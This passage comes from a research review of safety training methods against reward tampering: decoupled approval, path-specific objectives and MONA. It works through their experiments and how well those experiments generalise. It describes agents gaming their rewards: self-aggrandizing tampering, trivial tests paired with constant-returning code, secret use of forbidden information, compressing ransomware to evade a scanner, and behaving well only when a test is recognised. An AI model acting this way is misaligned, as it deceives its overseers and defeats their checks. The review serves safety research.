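| | 1,536 steps | About a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact approval | Not reported | 99.9% |
| Learned approval | 11.9% | Not run |

If $x$ is the percentage of intended behaviour with exact approval after 1,536 steps, the gap splits into

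$$99.9 - 11.9 = \underbrace{(99.9 - x)}_{\text{short training}} + \underbrace{(x - 11.9)}_{\text{learned approval}}.$$

Heath includes exact approval in his study but gives no score for it at this budget. If that score were 12%, short training would explain almost all of the 88-point gap, whereas at 90% the learned overseer would account for 78 of those points. The small number of episodes makes a low score plausible, but only running exact approval at this budget can confirm it. The run should use Heath's version of PPO, since differences in the algorithm could also affect the gap.

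Even then, $x$ would measure the performance lost to learned approval at only one training length, 1,536 steps. With little training, the agents with exact and learned approval may both fail for the same reason, so a bad overseer could look as good as an exact one. With more training, the agent with exact approval should improve, while the agent with learned approval might catch up, level off below it or start to hack. Heath notes that longer training could lead to either better performance or renewed hacking.

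An experimenter should therefore vary the approval error and the training budget separately, with several seeds for each combination. Heath's code already includes exact, noisy, deliberately wrong and learned overseers, which could supply the levels of error. It would help to measure how often each overseer correctly ranks pairs of actions in the states the agent visits, because accuracy on old records may not carry over to those states. Training should continue until the learning curves level off. Any remaining performance gap between exact and learned approval would then measure the loss from the overseer's errors, provided the experimenter reports the hacking rate beside it.

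## Whether the results carry over to larger systems

All three designs depend on assumptions that a simulator can satisfy or approximate. Decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts the score of every query equally and that the approver ranks actions correctly. Path-specific objectives assume that designers know which part of the environment is delicate and can separate it from the rest. They also need a usable causal model, as do current-reward agents that plan ahead. Outside a simulator, any of these assumptions can fail, which may lower performance as well as safety.

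### When tampering favours its own query

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption that all queries are corrupted equally is too strong for many real settings. It fails if some actions are *self-aggrandizing*, meaning that they raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. For example, an assistant might send its overseer a message arguing that messages of this kind deserve high marks.

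A variant of the two-state problem shows what happens then. The honest action still has a true approval of 1 and tampering has 0, but tampering now adds 10 points only if the query is also about tampering. Let $p$ be the agent's current probability of tampering. Because the agent draws its action and its query independently, a query about tampering coincides with actual tampering a fraction $p$ of the time, so its expected score is $10p$. The honest action always scores 1. Tampering therefore looks better as soon as $p$ passes 10%. The expected policy-gradient update is

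$$p(1-p)(10p-1),$$

where a positive value makes tampering more likely. At $p = 0.05$ the update is about $-0.024$ and tampering becomes rarer. At $p = 0.5$ it is $+1$ and tampering takes over. Without decoupling, the update would be $9p(1-p)$, which is positive at every probability. Decoupling still helps, but only an agent that seldom tampers to begin with.

If the honest action is better by $g$ points and self-favouring corruption adds $C$ points, the threshold is $g/C$. If tampering adds 100 points instead of 10, the threshold falls to 1%. Any further corruption that affects all queries equally still cancels, so the threshold does not change.

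Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can still avoid tampering if the probability of choosing a self-aggrandizing action is small enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work. In this example, the probability must be well below 10% because individual updates are noisy. At $p = 0.05$, the agent both tampers and queries approval for tampering in about one of every 400 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such step raises the probability to 12%, above the 10% threshold.

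This may be part of the reason decoupled approval worked in REALab, where corruption did not affect all queries equally. Agents that disturbed the blocks only by accident did so in about 6% of episodes, so the rate per step was far lower. A large language model might also start with a tiny probability of taking any particular tampering action. But a neural network generalises between similar actions, so their probabilities can add up. If a thousand variants each have a probability of 0.02%, and using one raises the score of them all, their combined probability of 20% is what matters.

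### A similar error in language-model training

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show that feedback errors can depend on the answer being scored. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a language model on people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of the model's own answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

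The experimenters first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give better answers when it used the word "AI" and worse ones when it didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for the annotators and preferred the better answers. The reward model trained on these preferences learned to favour the word itself. In 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version containing "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, with average scores of 5.84 and 5.23. On such pairs, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time. The reward model's error therefore raised the scores of some answers relative to others, a kind of error excluded by the assumptions of decoupled approval's proofs.

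The paper doesn't describe its result in these terms, and the mechanism differs from a self-aggrandizing action. The annotator's choices were accurate, and the error arose when the reward model generalised from them. Decoupling probably would not have prevented this error, because a separately sampled answer from the same model would show the same link between quality and the word.

During training, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. That figure overstates the effect of the corrupted reward, because answers with the word were in fact better, and picking the best of several answers with unbiased reward models also made the word more common. A cleaner test used the biased reward model to train two other language models, in which the word was not linked to better answers. The share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

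Attempts to suppress the bias also lowered performance. With one kind of reward model, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's more than 90% of the time, but nearly all contained the word "AI". Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but their win rates were 64% and 70%. The experimenters had built the link between the word and quality into the model, so the trade-off may be smaller in other settings. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training.

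### Approvers, delicate states and causal models outside the simulator

An accurate approver becomes harder to find as agents grow more capable, because longer tasks take them into situations that people know less well. Uesato and colleagues mention two proposals for helping the approver, *amplification*, in which the learned agent assists its own supervisor, and *debate*, which structures the task to make supervision easier. Either might help the approver rank actions more accurately, but an agent that advises its approver also has a new way to influence the score.

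A delicate state may be hard to separate from the work the agent is supposed to do. In the news simulator, a user's interests and loyalty are separate numbers. A real reader may come back because the service has given them a new interest, so a designer who treats return visits as robust gives the agent some credit for changing the reader's tastes. In software development, tests are part of the product and also measure its quality. If the designer treats the tests as delicate and scores the code against default tests, the agent gets no credit for writing better ones.

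Errors in the causal model can bring back the incentive that a path-specific objective is meant to remove. In the earlier example, a gossip recommender earned 5.85 expected clicks and a varied one 5.6, but path-specific scoring put the varied one ahead, 5 to 4.5. Suppose the designer estimates the "natural" drift in tastes from the records of a service that already promoted gossip. The designer might then attribute the entire rise of 3 percentage points per showing to the users. The substituted tastes would include that rise, so the gossip recommender would again score 5.85, against 5 for the varied one, and selection would favour it.

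Current-reward agents that plan have a related problem, because planning tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates. It is also harder to draw the right diagram for large training systems. Uesato and colleagues point out that many of these systems combine several loss functions, auxiliary tasks and optimisers working on different timescales, so the nominal reward may not describe everything the system optimises.

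### MONA's coding experiment

*MONA* also reports experiments with language models. In the coding experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Each episode had two steps:

1. The agent read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A fixed copy of the same model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instruction to check how much of the problem they covered.
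2. The agent wrote a program. Its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 points for each character of code.

An agent can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so, because the second step's reward also reinforces the choice of tests. Under MONA, the tests earn only the grader's score. The experimenters trained ten runs with each method on 649 problems, kept 500 others for evaluation, and measured true performance with high-quality tests that the agent had not written.

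The ordinary agent earned more observed reward than MONA's agent but did worse on the held-out tests. The paper gives the scores only as curves, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Samples of the agents' work show how the difference developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, although the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. By about 500 steps, when asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. For the same task, MONA's agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent later moved to programs that always returned a constant.

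The reward settings favored this hack. A 300-character solution loses 0.6 points to the length penalty, while a 50-character program that returns a constant loses 0.1. The grader's score for test quality contributed at most 0.1 points to the ordinary agent's total, so even a score of zero for trivial tests could not have offset the shorter program's 0.5-point advantage. Under MONA, the small weight doesn't change which tests score best, because no later reward is added to the grader's score. The contrast between the agents might have been smaller with a heavier weight on test quality or a lighter length penalty.

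In his interview with Lindner, Filan questioned whether myopic training explained the result. If the grader rewarded only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would not discourage the trivial ones. Lindner agreed that the grader probably had some preference for thorough tests despite its instructions, and said his team had not tried one that rewarded correctness alone. He defended the grader they used as a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't assess tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. He also pointed out that the ordinary agent had the same grader and still learned the hack. Both points can be right if myopic training removed the reward for trivial tests and the grader's preference gave the agent a reason to write better ones.

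The coding task also allowed a single-step hack, in which the agent writes a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner said this sometimes happened and that the length penalty was there to discourage it.

The experiment can't measure an alignment tax, because it has no agent trained on secure feedback. The experimenters could have trained one, since the dataset already included ten to twenty reliable tests for every problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve problems of this kind, so they weakened it before training with a prompt that called it a "bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to disregard the prompt. Without that prompt, the ordinary agent still learned to hack, but MONA's agent had nothing new to learn, which left little room to detect a loss in learning.

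The loan experiment also had two steps, and its outcome was similar when the agent made its own decisions. The ordinary agent scored higher by secretly using information it was supposed to ignore, while MONA's agent scored about as well as possible without that information.

Two steps is far fewer than the hundreds a software agent may take on a real project. Lindner told Filan that the team had started with more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but that the language models of the time did not explore well enough for training to work. He expected such experiments to be much easier by 2025, and said realistic demonstrations were the follow-up work he most wanted to see.

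One of the more complex attempts, in *MONA*'s appendix, had two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried various ways of signalling to each other but returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes. When ordinary training fails to find the profitable long-term strategy, myopic training loses no performance by comparison, so an early experiment on a hard task can make the performance loss look smaller than it will be for a more capable agent.

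### Why the tax might shrink as agents improve

A more capable standard agent is better at finding ways to tamper, so its true return can fall. Suppose it earns $H$ points in an honest episode and nothing in an episode where it tampers. If it tampers in a fraction $f$ of episodes, it averages $(1-f)H$. A safer agent that never tampers but loses a fraction $\tau$ of the honest return averages $(1-\tau)H$, so it does better whenever $f > \tau$.

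In the Unlock Door task, the decoupled agents' returns were 7% and 20% below the secure-feedback agent's. If a standard agent earned nothing when it tampered and matched the secure-feedback agent otherwise, the decoupled agents would outperform it once it tampered in more than 7% and 20% of episodes, respectively. The actual standard agent tampered in 78%. Any damage from tampering would lower these thresholds, and damage worth nine times the honest return would lower them to 0.7% and 2%.

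This argument compares the safer agent with the standard agent that a developer could actually deploy. The safer agent still falls just as far short of an ideal agent with secure feedback. The argument also depends on how often standard agents tamper on real tasks, which can't be measured in a simulator built to give them the opportunity.

### Why the tax might grow

An overseer cannot approve a good strategy without seeing why it is good. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its move 37 in their second game baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. The paper argues that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because a human overseer would not have predicted its value. A restricted agent would give up more performance as the best available strategies move further beyond what overseers understand.

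Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the problem. Commentators found move 37 unusual but did not dismiss it, and a top professional might have scored it highly. He thought some of the opening moves discovered by Go programs were better examples. They look bad at first, but looking ahead about ten moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200, can reveal their value. An overseer who could explore that far might approve them.

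Lindner accepted that MONA would miss some exceptional moves, but he expected it to produce agents well above human level because judging a proposal is easier than inventing one. He said he often recognises a student's research idea as excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself. He did not claim that MONA could match the best results outcome-based training might achieve with a well-specified reward.

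Filan proposed a direct test of this, and Lindner welcomed the idea. An experimenter would train a Go-playing agent with approval from an overseer program as strong as a good amateur, then measure how far the agent surpassed the overseer. Repeating the test with stronger overseers would show how the performance loss depends on the gap between overseer and agent. Go suits the test because the outcome of a game is a secure score.

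Short steps could also raise the cost. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, so each step has to be short enough that the agent can't do serious harm within it. Lindner suggested, for example, judging a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. An eight-hour task would then need eight judgements instead of one. A more capable agent could do more damage in an hour, so its steps might have to be even shorter. The cost may be small where training already optimises only one step ahead. Lindner noted that developers typically optimise a chatbot for a single response, which is close to MONA.

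The arguments that the performance loss will shrink and that it will grow can both be right, because they compare the restricted agent with different alternatives. Suppose that, as models improve, a secure-feedback agent's score rises from 10 to 20 and the restricted agent's from 9.5 to 14, while the standard agent's falls from 9 to 2 because it learns to tamper. The restricted agent then goes from scoring 5% below the secure-feedback agent to 30% below it, but its lead over the standard agent grows from 0.5 points to 12.

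### Advice on present systems

*MONA*, published in 2025, advises developers to improve monitoring before using the method on the systems of its time. It argues that developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, so the extra restriction was probably unnecessary. The paper makes an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

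Training against the monitor can teach an agent to evade it, as happened with the tampering detector in REALab. In the paper's example, an agent trained to make money discovers ransomware, which extorts payment by locking people's files, and learns to compress the code to get past a scanner. The paper compares this to selecting for bacteria that resist a weak antibiotic. Under MONA, the agent would benefit from compressing the code only if the overseer thought compression was useful.

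Lindner was somewhat more optimistic about near-term use. He told Filan that MONA could plausibly improve performance with current ways of designing AI systems, because it achieved better true results in the experiments, where the observed reward was wrong. He also thought that rewarding good first steps could help an agent explore, though he expected providing the approval to take more resources than the method saved in computation.

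Filan remained concerned about overseers who foresee a plan's good result but not the harmful means of reaching it. An overseer who foresaw less would see no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresaw more would object to it. Lindner thought this middle case unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but conceded that it could arise with a prediction market. He had no general method for designing approval that avoids it.

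Neither MONA nor decoupled approval guarantees how an agent will behave after training. Both remove a reward for certain behaviour, but a language model may have learned to behave that way elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues also ask whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper in new situations if checks prevented it from tampering throughout training.

### Criteria for judging the simulations

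A review of the evidence on loss of control over AI offers a systematic way to ask how far such experiments generalise. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and reward hacking. They used three criteria:

- *Construct validity:* does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
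- *Content validity:* does it cover all the important aspects of that property?
- *External validity:* do the findings hold in other settings, especially real ones?

The review assesses external validity by considering whether the sample is narrow, the conditions are unrealistic, or the experimenters' choices could have shaped the outcome. It also considers whether the method draws out the system's full ability and whether the system might recognise that it is being tested. No study in the review achieved high external validity.

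The review does not cover the simulations of decoupled approval, path-specific objectives or MONA, but its questions apply to them if the property being studied is the alignment tax.

| Question | Decoupled approval in REALab | Path-specific recommender | MONA's coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score measure the tax? | Partly: the approval came from an agent that had already solved the task | Partly: accuracy also rises when users become more predictable | Partly: there was no secure-feedback agent |
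| How many kinds of influence does it cover? | One: moving blocks | One: repeating topics | One main kind: writing easy tests |
| How broad is the sample? | Two tasks, two runs per agent | One simulator, 100 runs per method | One language model, ten runs per method |
| How realistic is the feedback? | A trained network scores any action at once | The simulator reveals every user's tastes | A language model grades tests written by a deliberately handicapped agent |
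| Did each method get a fair chance? | The best decoupled agent used a different algorithm from the baseline | All recommenders had the same gradient training | Settings let both methods work, without further tuning |

The tests by Opryshko and colleagues address the first question better because they include a secure-feedback agent, but they are less realistic because they rely on clean starting data and true dynamics.

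A capable language model, unlike a small network trained from scratch in a gridworld, could recognise a test and avoid tampering only when a task looks artificial. A standard agent built on such a model would score well in the test, and the safer design would appear to bring no benefit.

Uuk and colleagues call a claim "speculative" if the evidence is insufficient on any one of the three criteria. None of these experiments tested a realistic task of the kind a large agent would perform, so they would class a forecast of how much performance such an agent would lose under these methods as speculative. The label describes the quality of the evidence, so the forecast could still be right. It also doesn't undermine the narrower finding that decoupled approval reduced tampering in REALab. Their own ratings involve judgement and cover only systems available up to mid-2025, which they describe as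 a generation behind the frontier.

Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. This is less of an obstacle to measuring the alignment tax, which is the difference in performance between agents with and without a restriction when neither can tamper. An experimenter can measure it on ordinary coding tasks with secure tests, without giving a capable agent anything to tamper with.
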